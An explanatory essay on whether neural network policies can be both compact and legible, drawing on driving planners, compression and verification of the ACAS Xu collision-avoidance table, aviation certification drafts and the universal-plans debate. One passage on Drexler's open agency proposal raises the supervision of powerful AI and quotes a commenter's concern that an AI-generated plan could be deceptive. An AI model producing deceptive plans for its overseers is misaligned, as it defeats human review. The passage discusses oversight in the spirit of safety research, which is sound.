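# Neural network policies as compressed contingent plans: can a policy be both compact and legible?

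## Contingent plans, policies, and the meaning of compact and legible

A contingent plan is a plan that specifies an action for each observation, or each history of observations, that may occur while someone carries it out. "If the bridge is open, drive over it; if it is closed, take the ferry" is a very small one. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning*, gives the reason for making such plans: some decisions need knowledge that nobody has until the moment of acting, so whatever people settle in advance has to be conditional on what they will know by then. (Pollock and most engineers write "contingency plan" for the same thing.)

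A contingent plan written out in full is usually too large to store, so engineers look for smaller encodings, such as trained neural networks. But people cannot read a network as they would a list of instructions, and researchers disagree about whether any encoding can be both small enough to store and clear enough for a person to review.

### An unprotected left turn

Suppose a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, and the oncoming driver may or may not yield. If the car has to commit now to one fixed sequence of actions, that sequence must be safe in both cases, so the best option is to stay outside the intersection until the other car has passed and then turn. A contingent plan is better because the car can edge into the intersection and watch, then turn if the other car slows and hold back if it does not. Edging in also prompts the other driver to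 show what they intend.

Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021), in *Contingencies from Observations*, built this situation in a driving simulator and ran several planners 30 times each. They counted a run as near-expert if the car got through as quickly as an expert driver would, without a near-collision. Their contingent planner had 28 near-expert runs. A planner restricted to one fixed path for the car completed every turn but had no near-expert runs, because it always waited. Another planner, which assumed that the other driver would go along with whatever the car planned, had 9. It went ahead every time and nearly crashed whenever the other driver did not yield. The team scripted the other drivers and chose situations in which branching matters, so the results don't show how often such situations occur on real roads.

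A newer simulation gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner that predicts how the other driver would react to each move the car might make. In 20 left turns, it had no collisions and one deadlock. Four simpler variants built on the same software each had one or two collisions and between two and six deadlocks. A difference of one collision in 20 runs could easily be luck, but the deadlock figures are slightly stronger evidence.

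### States, observations and policies

A state describes the situation at one moment, and Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, follow the usual convention that it contains everything relevant to the decision. In the left turn, the state includes the position and speed of both cars and the other driver's intention. An observation is what the sensors deliver, which here means the positions and speeds but not the intention. Partial observability means that the observations leave part of the state unknown. The car can recover some of the missing information from its past observations, such as whether the other car has slowed since the car edged forward.

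A policy is any rule that maps a state, or a history of observations, to an action. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the driving literature, likewise defines it as a function from the information available so far to a control input. The review draws the intersection case as a single path that splits at a "branching time" into one branch for a driver who yields and another for a driver who does not.

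A policy table lists a policy's action for each state. Boutilier and colleagues use the example of an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory. Five locations, five levels of tidiness and four yes/no facts, such as whether there is mail and whether the robot has coffee, make 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states. The robot's policy table therefore has 400 rows, each holding one of seven actions, and a person could read all of it in an afternoon.

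### How large a plan becomes

Few problems are that small. A plan for a partially observable problem takes the form of a tree, in which each node holds an action and each branch leaving it stands for one possible observation. Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2007), in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*, give the size. With m possible observations at each step and k steps, the number of nodes is

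1 + m + m² + … + mᵏ⁻¹ = (mᵏ − 1) / (m − 1).

A contingent plan written as a tree has 7 nodes if it covers three steps with two possible observations at each. With ten observations and ten steps, it has 1,111,111,111. At one byte per node, that tree would fit on a phone, but a person reading one node per second without a break would need 35 years to finish it. So a plan can be easy to store but too long to read. With 20 steps, the tree would also be impractical to store, since it would have about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ nodes and take up about 11 million terabytes. A car that makes two decisions per second takes 20 steps in ten seconds.

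Finding the plan is harder than writing it down, because a search has to consider the actions that the finished plan will leave out. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, gives the number of nodes at depth t of the search tree as |A|ᵗ|Ω|ᵗ, where |A| is the number of actions and |Ω| the number of observations. With three actions and ten observations, the tree has about 590 trillion nodes at depth ten. Many driving systems therefore build a short tree for the next few seconds, act on it, and build another. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) prunes its tree after adding each level to stop this growth, and falls back on a safe manoeuvre if no acceptable branch remains. Planning on the move uses less memory than storing a policy, but more computation at the moment of decision.

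Policy tables grow just as quickly. A problem described by n yes/no variables has 2ⁿ states (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2012, *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*), so its table needs 2ⁿ rows. Ten variables give 1,024 rows, and thirty give about 1.07 billion.

A huge policy table does not imply an unreadable policy, as an example from Pollock shows. In it, 300 numbered blocks sit on a table, and a panel holds 300 matching buttons. Pushing a button costs two dollars and sends a robot arm to remove that block, which earns 100 dollars. On average half the blocks are greasy, and the arm lifts a greasy block only one time in ten. The player has 300 chances to push, and may pay a dollar between pushes to see which blocks remain. Each block is on the table or off it, and greasy or not, so there are 2⁶⁰⁰ states, or about 10¹⁸⁰. The universe has an estimated 10⁷⁸ elementary particles,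 so nobody could store a policy that lists every state. Yet everyone Pollock asked immediately gave the best plan, which is to push each button once and never pay to look. The puzzle is hardly typical, because Pollock chose it to expose a weakness in a family of planning algorithms.

### Neural networks and compression

A neural network policy is a long arithmetic formula that takes a state, written as a list of numbers, and produces a decision. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple further step, such as replacing negative results with zero. The last layer produces one score for each action, and the policy picks the action with the highest score. Each decision takes one run from input to output, called a forward pass. A training algorithm sets the weights. It starts from random values, then repeatedly measures how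 far the network's output is from what the designers want (such as the entries of an existing policy table, or actions that earn a high reward) and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. In general, no single weight corresponds to a row of a policy table.

A network can take up far less space than a policy table. For a problem with 30 yes/no variables and five actions, the table needs three bits per row, or about 400 megabytes in total. A network with 30 inputs, two layers of 50 units and five outputs has 4,355 adjustable numbers, which take up about 17 kilobytes at the usual 32 bits each. The network is about 23,000 times smaller than the table, though this comparison does not establish whether its actions would be any good.

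Besides their own planner, Rhinehart and colleagues trained a network by trial and error on the left turn. When it controlled only acceleration, the network learned to complete the turn every time without a collision, after many collisions during training. When it controlled throttle, steering and brakes, its success rate never exceeded 60%. Such a network contains no tree of branches. The researchers say policies of this kind can represent contingent plans implicitly, and they consider it an advantage of their own planner that its planned behaviour is explicit and can be inspected.

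Lossless compression allows an exact reconstruction of the original, as with a zipped file. If the car must brake whenever a pedestrian is on the crossing, one rule can replace every row with a pedestrian there without losing information. Lossy compression discards some of the original to save more space, as an mp3 file does with music. A network trained to imitate a policy table, as engineers have done with a table for aircraft collision avoidance, is normally lossy, so its action differs from the table's in some states. Fidelity is the share of states in which the compressed policy chooses the same action as the original. For a table of 1.07 billion rows, 99% fidelity means the action differs in more than ten million states, and fidelity does not measure whether those differences are harmless or lead to collisions.

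### Compact and legible as things to measure

A policy is compact if it takes far fewer bits to store than the policy table. A claim of compactness should state the policy's size, whether in bits, weights, tree nodes or lines of a program. Bäckström and Jonsson mention a stricter meaning, common in theoretical work, in which the compressed size may grow no faster than a power of the logarithm of the full size. For a table of 2ⁿ rows, that is a power of n. They also distinguish compressing a plan for storage from compressing it for use. A zipped policy table is small, but that doesn't help a car that must unzip it before every decision. They report that, in the general case, a plan covering every state from which the goal can be reached cannot be compact, quick to use and correct all at once. This result is about planning problems as a whole, and particular problems may be exceptions, as Pollock's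 blocks are.

"Legible" is harder to define, partly because people mean different things by reading a policy. They may want to understand a single decision. For example, if the car is at an intersection and an oncoming car is 40 metres away and slowing, what will the policy do, and what would have to change for it to do something else? They may want to know how the policy behaves in every state, including states nobody has thought to ask about. Or they may want the reasons for its actions, such as the goal an action serves and the prediction it depends on.

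An encoding can do well on one of these and badly on another. A policy table makes any single decision easy to look up, but it is too long to read in full and gives no reasons. "Push each button once" states the whole policy in four words, but explaining why takes some arithmetic. A first push on a block removes it 55% of the time. A second push on the same block succeeds less than 5% of the time, and with only 300 chances it would take the place of a first push on another block.

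For comparing policies, a policy is legible if, in limited time, a competent person can predict what it will do and find a fault in it, both of which can be tested.

In the prediction test, a reader gets a policy and a state and has a fixed time to name the policy's action. The score is the share of correct answers, and it should be compared with a baseline. If the right action is "wait" in 80% of the states, a reader who doesn't understand the policy can score 80% by always answering "wait".

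In the fault test, an experimenter plants an error, for example by changing the policy so that the car turns when a parked van hides the oncoming lane. Readers then have a fixed time to find it. False alarms must count against them, or they would do best by objecting to everything. This test is closer to what a reviewer does than the prediction test is, and the two can give different results, because a reader can predict ordinary cases very well and never look at the rare state that contains the error. Both scores depend on the reader and the time allowed as well as on the policy, so a claim that a policy "is interpretable" is hard to assess if it doesn't specify them.

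### Why anyone would want to read a plan

One reason comes from proposals for supervising powerful AI systems. Eric Drexler argues for dividing planning and action among separate systems instead of building a single opaque agent that does both. Several generative models would propose plans for a goal that people have set, and independent critics would compare the proposals. Other systems would then carry out the chosen plan in limited steps, under budgets and schedules, while monitors watched the results and prompted revisions. In his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, people choose among the plans with advice from AI systems.

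All of this requires a plan that exists outside the system that produced it, in a form others can examine. Drexler writes that the systems that execute a plan must be able to interpret it as actions, that people may be able to interpret it "with caveats", and that a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. If the plan were a neural network, the executing system could interpret it, but a human reviewer would be left with thousands of numbers. One commenter under *the open agency model*, the LessWrong forum's copy of the essay, doubts that a written plan is enough and wants reviewers to examine the network's internal activity while it generates the plan, for evidence that the plan is not deceptive.

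Drexler intends this division of labour for projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. He says a single system may handle narrow tasks, such as driving and board games, efficiently and without trouble. The left turn therefore illustrates the review problem on a small scale, but his proposal was not meant for cases like it.

There are four views on whether a policy can be both compact and legible. The first is that it cannot, because the compression that makes a policy small also destroys the structure a reader would need. The second is that some policies are both, and that designers should aim for what the computer scientist Donald Michie called the human window, the range of representations that a person can both understand and carry out. The third is that the compact network is unreadable and should be given a separate, larger account that people can read. The fourth is that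 nobody needs to read the policy if a mathematical proof or some other check can show that it stays within stated limits.

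## An aircraft collision-avoidance table compressed a thousandfold

Engineers have put one very large policy table through compression, simulation and formal verification (a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property in every case the proof covers). The table comes from an early version of ACAS Xu, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft, which issues instructions to turn when another aircraft comes too close. In 2016, Julian, Lopez and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network a thousand times smaller (*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). Other researchers later found situations in which networks of this kind steer a drone into a collision.

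### The table

Seven quantities describe an encounter between the drone and the other aircraft, called the intruder: the distance between the two, the direction from the drone to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely apart in height, and the system's previous instruction. Once a second the system issues one of five instructions, called advisories: a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second), a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary.

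The designers computed the table by dynamic programming, a method that works out the value of an action from the value of the situations it leads to. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the calculation as

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′).

Q(s, a) is the score of advisory a in state s. R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the encounter will be in state s′ one second later. The sum runs over every s′, the maximum is the score of the best advisory in each, and γ is a discount factor that makes the scores converge. All scores start at zero, and the computer repeats the update until they stop changing.

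Some of the real systems were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built simplified open-source versions. Their reward penalises near-collisions, but it also penalises alerts and changes of direction, because a system that keeps ordering needless turns is of little use. The resulting policy may therefore accept a small risk of collision in return for fewer alerts.

For ACAS Xu, the calculation produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Engineers made the table 180 times smaller by dropping grid points in regions where the scores change smoothly. The remaining 120 million states have five scores each, and these 600 million numbers take up more than 2 GB. A person reading one state per second without a break would need almost four years to finish. A phone could easily hold the table, but it may still be too large for certified aircraft hardware (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023, *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu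 Neural Network Verification*).

### Folding the table

Julian and colleagues first tried a method they named origami compression, which finds parts of the table that are nearly the same and stores them once. They split the table into 25 smaller ones of 24 million scores each, one for each pairing of previous and next advisory. From each smaller table they subtracted its lowest score across the vertical-separation times, and they stored those minimums separately. Many of the remainders were very similar.

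To decide which tables to merge, they calculated the standard deviation of the differences between two tables and divided it by the average range of scores in the two. If the result fell below a chosen tolerance, one table could be used for both. They also compared each table with mirror images of the others, since turning left from an intruder on the right mirrors turning right from an intruder on the left. To recover a score, the system finds the shared table, flips it if necessary, and adds back the minimum.

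At the strictest tolerance, 15 of the 25 tables remained and took up 813 MB. At the loosest, a single table replaced all 25 and the total was 173 MB. Some of this saving probably comes from storing the scores with less precision. Each extra table adds about 46 MB, roughly the size of 24 million two-byte scores, whereas the figure of more than 2 GB for the original is based on four bytes per score. Earlier work on a related system had found that two bytes were enough.

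Looking up a state by hand in the folded version takes only one addition per score. But even the smallest version holds tens of millions of numbers, so folding made the policy no more practical to read in full.

### Training a network to imitate the table

In the second method, the researchers trained a network to reproduce the scores. The network takes the seven quantities as inputs and produces five scores, with six layers in between. The researchers chose layer sizes that gave about 600,000 weights, which take up 2.4 MB at four bytes each. Training passed the whole table through the network 1,200 times, which took four days on a machine with four graphics processors.

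The usual way to train such a network is to minimise the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the network's scores and the table's. This works badly here because the best two advisories often have almost the same score. Suppose the scores are costs, so that lower is better, and a left turn costs 10.0 while a right turn costs 10.5. If the network outputs 10.3 and 10.2, the drone turns right instead of left. If it outputs 9.7 and 10.8, the drone still turns left. Every output is off by 0.3, so the mean squared error is the same in both cases.

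Julian and colleagues used an asymmetric loss instead of ordinary mean squared error. It adds a penalty when the network overestimates the cost of the best advisory or underestimates the cost of any other, because those errors can change the decision. The added penalty is four times larger for the best advisory, to balance the four others in each state. The network kept the table's turning advisories 72–74% of the time with mean squared error and 90–94% of the time with the asymmetric loss.

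The network outputs a score for every advisory, instead of only naming the best one, because ACAS Xu needs the scores. Its sensors are imperfect, so it considers several possible positions for the intruder, weights each by its probability, and picks the advisory with the best combined score.

### Fidelity, near-collisions and running time

The researchers then tested every version in more than 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. The table shows the results and the share of states in which compression changed the best advisory.

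| Version | Size | Best advisory changed | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | over 2 GB | – | 1.546 | 55.5% |
| Origami, 15 tables | 813 MB | 0.34% | 1.545 | 55.5% |
| Origami, 8 tables | 493 MB | 0.36% | 1.545 | 55.6% |
| Origami, 7 tables | 447 MB | 5.98% | 1.296 | 65.3% |
| Origami, 1 table | 173 MB | 11.61% | 1.554 | 62.6% |
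| Neural network | 2.4 MB | 2.07% | 1.272 | 53.1% |

The network's advisory differs from the table's in 2.07% of states, or about 2.5 million. These errors are more common where the table advises a turn, since the network keeps only 90–94% of those advisories. It still reaches 98% agreement overall because most states call for no turn. The network also orders the best two advisories differently from the table in 24% of states, compared with 7% for the finest origami version. This could matter when the system combines scores from several possible positions.

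How closely a compressed version matched the original table was a poor guide to its safety in these simulations. Merging eight tables into seven saved only 46 MB and changed the best advisory in about 6% of states, yet near-collisions fell, apparently because the system issued more alerts. The network matched the original table less closely than the finest origami version did, but it had 18% fewer near-collisions than the original and issued fewer alerts.

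Julian and colleagues think the network did better than the table because it is smooth. The table has scores only at its grid points, and between them the system uses the scores from the nearest one, which gives the alerting regions jagged edges. The network accepts any position as input. In one simulated encounter, the network's first left turn came slightly earlier than the table's, and the drone passed safely in front of the intruder. With the table, the drone turned left, then reversed direction, trying to pass behind, and the encounter ended in a near-collision.

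However, the difference in near-collisions is fairly small. If every encounter had counted equally, there would have been about 190 cases against 230, and the paper gives no margin of error. The simulations also concentrated on near misses, and the researchers wanted to test a broader set of encounters before concluding that the network reduces alerts.

The network's main disadvantage was speed. One decision took 0.32 milliseconds, about 100 times longer than looking up a table entry, though an optimised software library cut the time to 0.077 milliseconds. Origami was about 30% slower than a direct lookup. For a system that makes one decision per second, all of these methods are fast enough, at least on the computer used for the test.

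A person could read the whole network in a week at one weight per second, compared with almost four years for the table, but would learn almost nothing from the weights about when the drone will turn. Researchers look at maps instead. They fix everything except the intruder's position and colour each point by the advisory the network would issue if the intruder were there. Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation*, describe a tool that draws such maps and updates them immediately when the user changes a setting. They built it because manual inspection is still an essential step in certifying aircraft systems.

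Each map is easy to read, but there are many of them. Julian and Kochenderfer's simplified horizontal system has 41 intruder headings, 81 vertical-separation times and 5 previous advisories, which makes 16,605 maps for a single pair of speeds. Looking at each one for ten seconds would take 46 hours, and a fault that covers a few points on one map would be easy to miss.

### Searching backwards from collisions

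Later versions divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each has six layers of 50 neurons, and together they have just under 600,000 weights, about the same as the single network of 2016. The system needs to run only one of them for each decision.

These networks became a popular test for verification methods, but most proofs concerned a single decision. For example, a proof might show that the networks always advise a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. That does not rule out a collision, because each turn changes the situation for the next decision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole sequence of decisions and movements.

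Bak and Tran made the drone's task easier than it would be in reality. The intruder flew in a straight line at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the drone followed every advisory exactly and immediately. They reasoned that a real system should at least be safe under these conditions.

Their search went backwards in time from near mid-air collisions, which Julian and Kochenderfer define as separations of less than 500 feet horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically. They divided these situations into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading, previous advisory, and whether the aircraft were flying level or converging in height. For each group, they calculated every situation the aircraft could have been in one second earlier, ran the networks on those situations, and kept only the ones in which the networks would have issued the advisory that led to the collision. They then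 went back another second, and so on.

If the search runs out of earlier situations, no encounter can end in that group of collisions. If it reaches a situation with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete path from ordinary flight to a collision.

A range of positions contains infinitely many points, so nobody can run a network on all of them. Bak and Tran therefore rounded the inputs before they reached the networks, at first in steps of 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. This leaves a finite number of inputs, and a computer can try them all. Because rounding changes the system slightly, they replayed each collision path on the original networks without rounding. If the drone avoided the collision in the replay, they halved one of the steps and searched again.

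The search usually found a collision in less than a minute on a large server, and the aircraft also collided in the replay with the original networks. In one case, a slow drone began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but the intruder still hit it. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this.

In a more worrying case, the intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the drone, flying at 114, was already clear of its path. The networks then turned the drone right for nearly a minute, until the two aircraft were 253 feet apart. Going by the speeds and headings that Bak and Tran list, the intruder would have missed the drone by more than 4,000 feet if the drone had flown straight on.

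This case also exposes a weakness in how designers judge such systems. They usually simulate many encounters and compare the number of near-collisions with and without the system. A system can do well in that comparison and still cause some collisions, as long as it prevents far more.

A third collision involved a much slower intruder, at 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the end, the advisory jumped from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder was almost directly behind the drone, and its direction changed from −180 degrees to +180 degrees. Those two numbers describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input scale. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

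Many of the failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried restricting the drone's speed. With the drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and with finer rounding steps, they proved in 32 minutes that no collision could occur. The proof covers only the version with rounded inputs and a rather narrow set of conditions, since 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than airliners usually cruise. At a lower range of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original networks with the drone flying at 964 feet per second.

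Julian and Kochenderfer had already proved their simplified systems safe in 2019, using a different method that allowed for some pilot delay and sensor error. This doesn't contradict the later result, because their horizontal system had smaller networks and a shorter range, and both aircraft flew at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. At those two speeds, Bak and Tran's method also proved the larger networks safe with rounded inputs in about a minute.

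### How rarely simulation finds the failures

Bak and Tran also checked whether random simulation would have found the same problems. They simulated 1.5 million encounters, the same number as in the earlier safety studies, and repeated this 100 times. When the two aircraft were at the same height, each batch had about 17 collisions, or one in 88,000 encounters. When they were converging in height, the average was 0.07 collisions per batch, or roughly one in 21 million encounters, so most batches had none.

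The collisions found by simulation were also less varied. In 150 million simulated encounters at the same height, the fastest drone to collide was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882. Someone who had seen only the simulations might have concluded that any drone flying faster than 500 feet per second was safe.

Sheikhi and Bak got similar results in 2023. When they randomized all the starting conditions and the intruder flew straight, about eight in a million encounters at the same height ended in a collision. That rate rose to between 400 and 600 in a million when the intruder held a steady turn. They said the available tools still could not verify the full system, though they acknowledged that rounding the inputs makes the problem easier.

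These simulations don't measure the risk in real airspace, because they drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole permitted range. Real traffic isn't spread evenly, and it may be very rare for an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second to come up behind a drone flying at 114.

### Whether the original table has the same faults

In their paper's title, Bak and Tran blame the neural network compression, but they report testing only the networks. They did not replay the collisions with the original table. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether compression introduced the faults or the table already had them.

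The table was not free of collisions. In the 2016 simulations it had slightly more near-collisions than the network, including the encounter in which the drone reversed its turn too late. Its scores are a compromise between safety and alerts, and they depend on assumptions about how intruders are likely to fly. MathWorks warns in *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* that a poor choice of how to fill the gaps between grid points can itself cause collisions.

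The collisions may have different causes. The drone that turned as soon as the intruder came into range and still collided may have had too short a range, and a table with the same range could fail in the same way. The collision in which the direction jumped from −180 to +180 degrees looks more like a fault of the networks. Both ends of the scale describe the same physical situation, so a table's entries there should agree, but training doesn't force a network's outputs to agree. The right turn into the intruder's path could have either cause.

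Anyone with the table could easily replay these encounters, since the longest lasts 159 seconds and needs one decision per second. Outside researchers may not have been able to do this because parts of the ACAS X family were still under development and not public.

### Keeping the table where the network deviates

If the table is the standard to meet, engineers can keep the network and store pieces of the table only where the two disagree. Damour and colleagues (2021) proposed this hybrid in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They divide the possible encounters into small boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table. Verification software works out every advisory the network could issue inside each box. If all of them match advisories the table gives for that box, the drone can rely on the network there. Otherwise, the drone carries that piece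 of the table as a "safety net". In flight, a simple check determines which box the encounter falls in and whether to use the network or the stored piece.

*CertifAI* (2023), a set of slides from ANITI, an artificial intelligence institute in Toulouse, reports how often the networks pass this test. With both speeds fixed, there are 304,000 boxes, and the original networks provably matched the table in 84% of them. Networks trained in a different way reached 94%. With the speeds free to vary, there are about 37 million boxes, and the best set of networks matched the table in 93.4% of them, which took 29 days of computing to check. The same check would have taken more than a year for the original networks.

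The remaining 6.6% is about 2.4 million boxes. If the drone stored each box as an upper and a lower limit for five quantities, at four bytes per number, the safety net would need about 97 MB, compared with 3 MB for the networks. A more efficient index would reduce this, and 97 MB is a small fraction of the 4 GB that the slides give for the full table, but the thousandfold compression depends on tolerating the disagreements.

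The hybrid guarantees agreement with the table, but it does not guarantee that the drone never collides, because it reproduces any fault in the table. It also loses any improvement the network made on the table inside the boxes that the safety net covers. For a reviewer, though, it has the clear advantage of a list of every disagreement between the network and the table.

Christensen and colleagues developed a similar safety net for openCAS, an open-source version of the ACAS X logic. Theirs stores only the points where the networks are known to fail. They describe the networks and safety net together as a framework for "100 % assurance" of small neural networks, meaning that the output always matches the table.

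### Standards and certification in 2025 and 2026

ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for crewed aircraft, uses tables. It gained approval for European airspace in March 2025, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, and airlines are installing it in place of the older TCAS II as they update their equipment. The networks of 2016 to 2022 imitated an early prototype of the version for unmanned aircraft and have since served mainly as a research benchmark.

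A network-based version can't be certified in the usual way until the industry has an accepted standard for machine learning in aircraft. EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, and the engineering body SAE International have had a joint committee drafting one since 2019. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau and colleagues (2022) used the committee's early drafts to work out how a manufacturer might argue that an ACAS Xu network is safe, and cautioned that the final standard could have different requirements.

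The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), explain why existing standards don't fit machine-learning models. People design conventional aircraft software for other people to understand, and an auditor can trace each piece of code back to a requirement. According to the slides, people cannot directly understand the design of a complex machine-learning model or trace its low-level design directly to what the system is supposed to do.

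The draft deals with this mainly by controlling how developers build and test a model and by limiting where they may use it. The first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. This includes a network that imitates a finished table but not a policy trained by trial and error. The committee has left reinforcement learning for a second edition.

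The draft's other limit, that it applies only up to assurance level C, may be a bigger obstacle for collision avoidance. Aviation software has assurance levels from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. A manufacturer could not use the draft for a collision-avoidance network that the safety assessment put at level A or B.

According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency already requires developers to show complete coverage of the conditions in which an AI component will operate, with no critical gaps. Simulating 1.5 million encounters would not meet that requirement on its own.

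In August 2025 the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from its first SAE ballot and hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. As of autumn 2026, EUROCAE's page for the working group, WG-114, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

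## The claim that a trained network is a compressed plan

The ACAS Xu network is literally a compressed plan, because engineers computed the full table first and then trained the network to imitate it. Most neural network policies are trained without such a table. When a driving network learns by trial and error, nobody writes out the complete plan, and for most driving problems nobody could. People who call such a network a compressed plan are describing what it computes, regardless of how it was trained.

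### What the claim means

Take a complete contingent plan T, which gives an action T(h) for every history of observations h. Now take a network with a memory, meaning a list of numbers that it carries over from one step to the next. At each step the network receives the latest observation o and the memory m, and it produces an action a and an updated memory m′:

(a, m′) = f(o, m; θ).

Here θ is the network's weights, which stay fixed while it is in use. The strongest form of the claim is that a equals T(h) for every history that may occur, so one forward pass returns the same action as a lookup in the complete plan. If each observation contains the whole state, the network needs no memory, and T is an ordinary policy table.

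*Universal Planning* (Ginsberg, 1989) defines a universal plan as an arbitrary function from possible situations to actions. A network with fixed weights and no random element is such a function, so someone with unlimited time could run it in every state and write the results into a table. This is true even of a network that always brakes, so the claim that a trained network is a compressed plan is only interesting if the table is a good plan and the weights store its entries rather than a method for working them out.

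The network's finite memory limits the strongest form of the claim. Its fifty 32-bit numbers can take at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰ different values. If the car can receive ten different observations at each step, the number of possible histories exceeds that after 482 steps, or about four minutes at two decisions per second. From then on the network must treat some histories alike, which is harmless only if they require the same actions.

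### Ginsberg's counting argument

In 1987, Marcel Schoppers proposed that robots in unpredictable surroundings carry a stored reaction for every situation, so they could read their sensors and act at once. Ginsberg used a counting argument to object that the stored plan would be far too big.

Suppose a robot has n sensors that each report yes or no, and a controls that are each on or off. The sensors can give 2ⁿ different readings, and the controls can be set in 2ᵃ ways, so there are (2ᵃ) to the power 2ⁿ different plans. Now suppose the robot stores its plan as a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates with two inputs and one output each. There are 16 types of gate. A circuit with g gates has 2g + a connections to specify, and each can come from any of the g gates or n sensors. The number of different circuits is therefore at most 16ᵍ(g + n)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ. If there are fewer circuits than plans,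 some plans have no circuit of that size. Taking logarithms, a circuit for every plan requires

4g + (2g + a) log₂(g + n) ≥ a · 2ⁿ.

With one control, nearly all plans need a circuit of at least 63 gates for 10 sensors, about 20 million for 30 sensors, and about 15 billion for 40. This is because there are too few smaller circuits to cover more than a small fraction of the plans. Allowing slightly different movements doesn't help much, because even a circuit that only decides whether to act has one control, so the same minimums apply.

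One of Ginsberg's examples was a robot that has to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", with more than 9! (362,880) arrangements to prepare for. Another was chess, where moving one piece by a single square can change the best move completely, so he saw no reason to expect a plan of reasonable size. He accepted approximate plans for activities such as walking or playing a video game, but thought them too rigid for tasks where an agent should be able to do better by thinking longer. He objected to preparing for every situation, but did not deny that an agent could prepare for all the reasonably likely ones.

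### Replies from Schoppers and Chapman

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) presented a universal plan as a cache, a store of precomputed answers. Schoppers argued for using more memory to save time on each decision, without going to the extreme. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from caches that cover only some situations. Ginsberg's counting argument is aimed at the first kind.

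Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, objected to this argument. The same count would imply that vision needs a circuit whose size is exponential in the number of pixels, and that business data processing takes exponential work in the number of records. Computers do both, because neither task is an arbitrary function. Most theoretically possible inputs never occur, and the rest fall into groups whose members can be handled the same way.

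Blockhead is a program that copies a stack of labelled blocks. It was demonstrated with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and its decision-making part had 152 gates. It uses movable markers to keep track of a few places in the scene. It finds the bottom of the stack it has to copy, looks for another block with the same label, clears away whatever is on top of that block, puts the block in place and moves up one. Blockhead never distinguishes between arrangements that differ only in which blocks are in the way, because that doesn't matter to the task. The routine takes a few paragraphs to explain.

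However, the figure of 152 gates understates the computation Blockhead needs, because it leaves out the visual system, which moves the markers and does much of the processing. In this program, the visual system read the positions of the blocks directly from a data structure. The markers are also a kind of memory, so Blockhead isn't a pure function of its current sensor readings. Ginsberg had complained that Nils Nilsson's earlier solution to the fruitcake problem relied on sensors made for the purpose, such as one that reported how much of the word was finished. This complaint applies less to Blockhead, because its markers could be used for many other tasks.

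In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) rejected the assumption that the sensors are independent, and counted possible situations instead of sensor readings. He estimated that an average plan for w possible states grows in proportion to w / log w. In a world of N blocks, w is roughly Nᴺ, but real universal plans grow only as N³. Going from 10 blocks to 20 raises the number of states from 10 billion to about 10²⁶, while the plan becomes about eight times larger.

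Variables make the difference. "If any block x is on top of the block you need, put x on the table" is one rule, and it applies to every block that x could be. Without variables, the plan needs a separate rule for each. Schoppers derived a general formula, in which the expected size of a plan grows as

(w / log w)ᴱ, where E = 1 / log_p(p + (b − 1)v).

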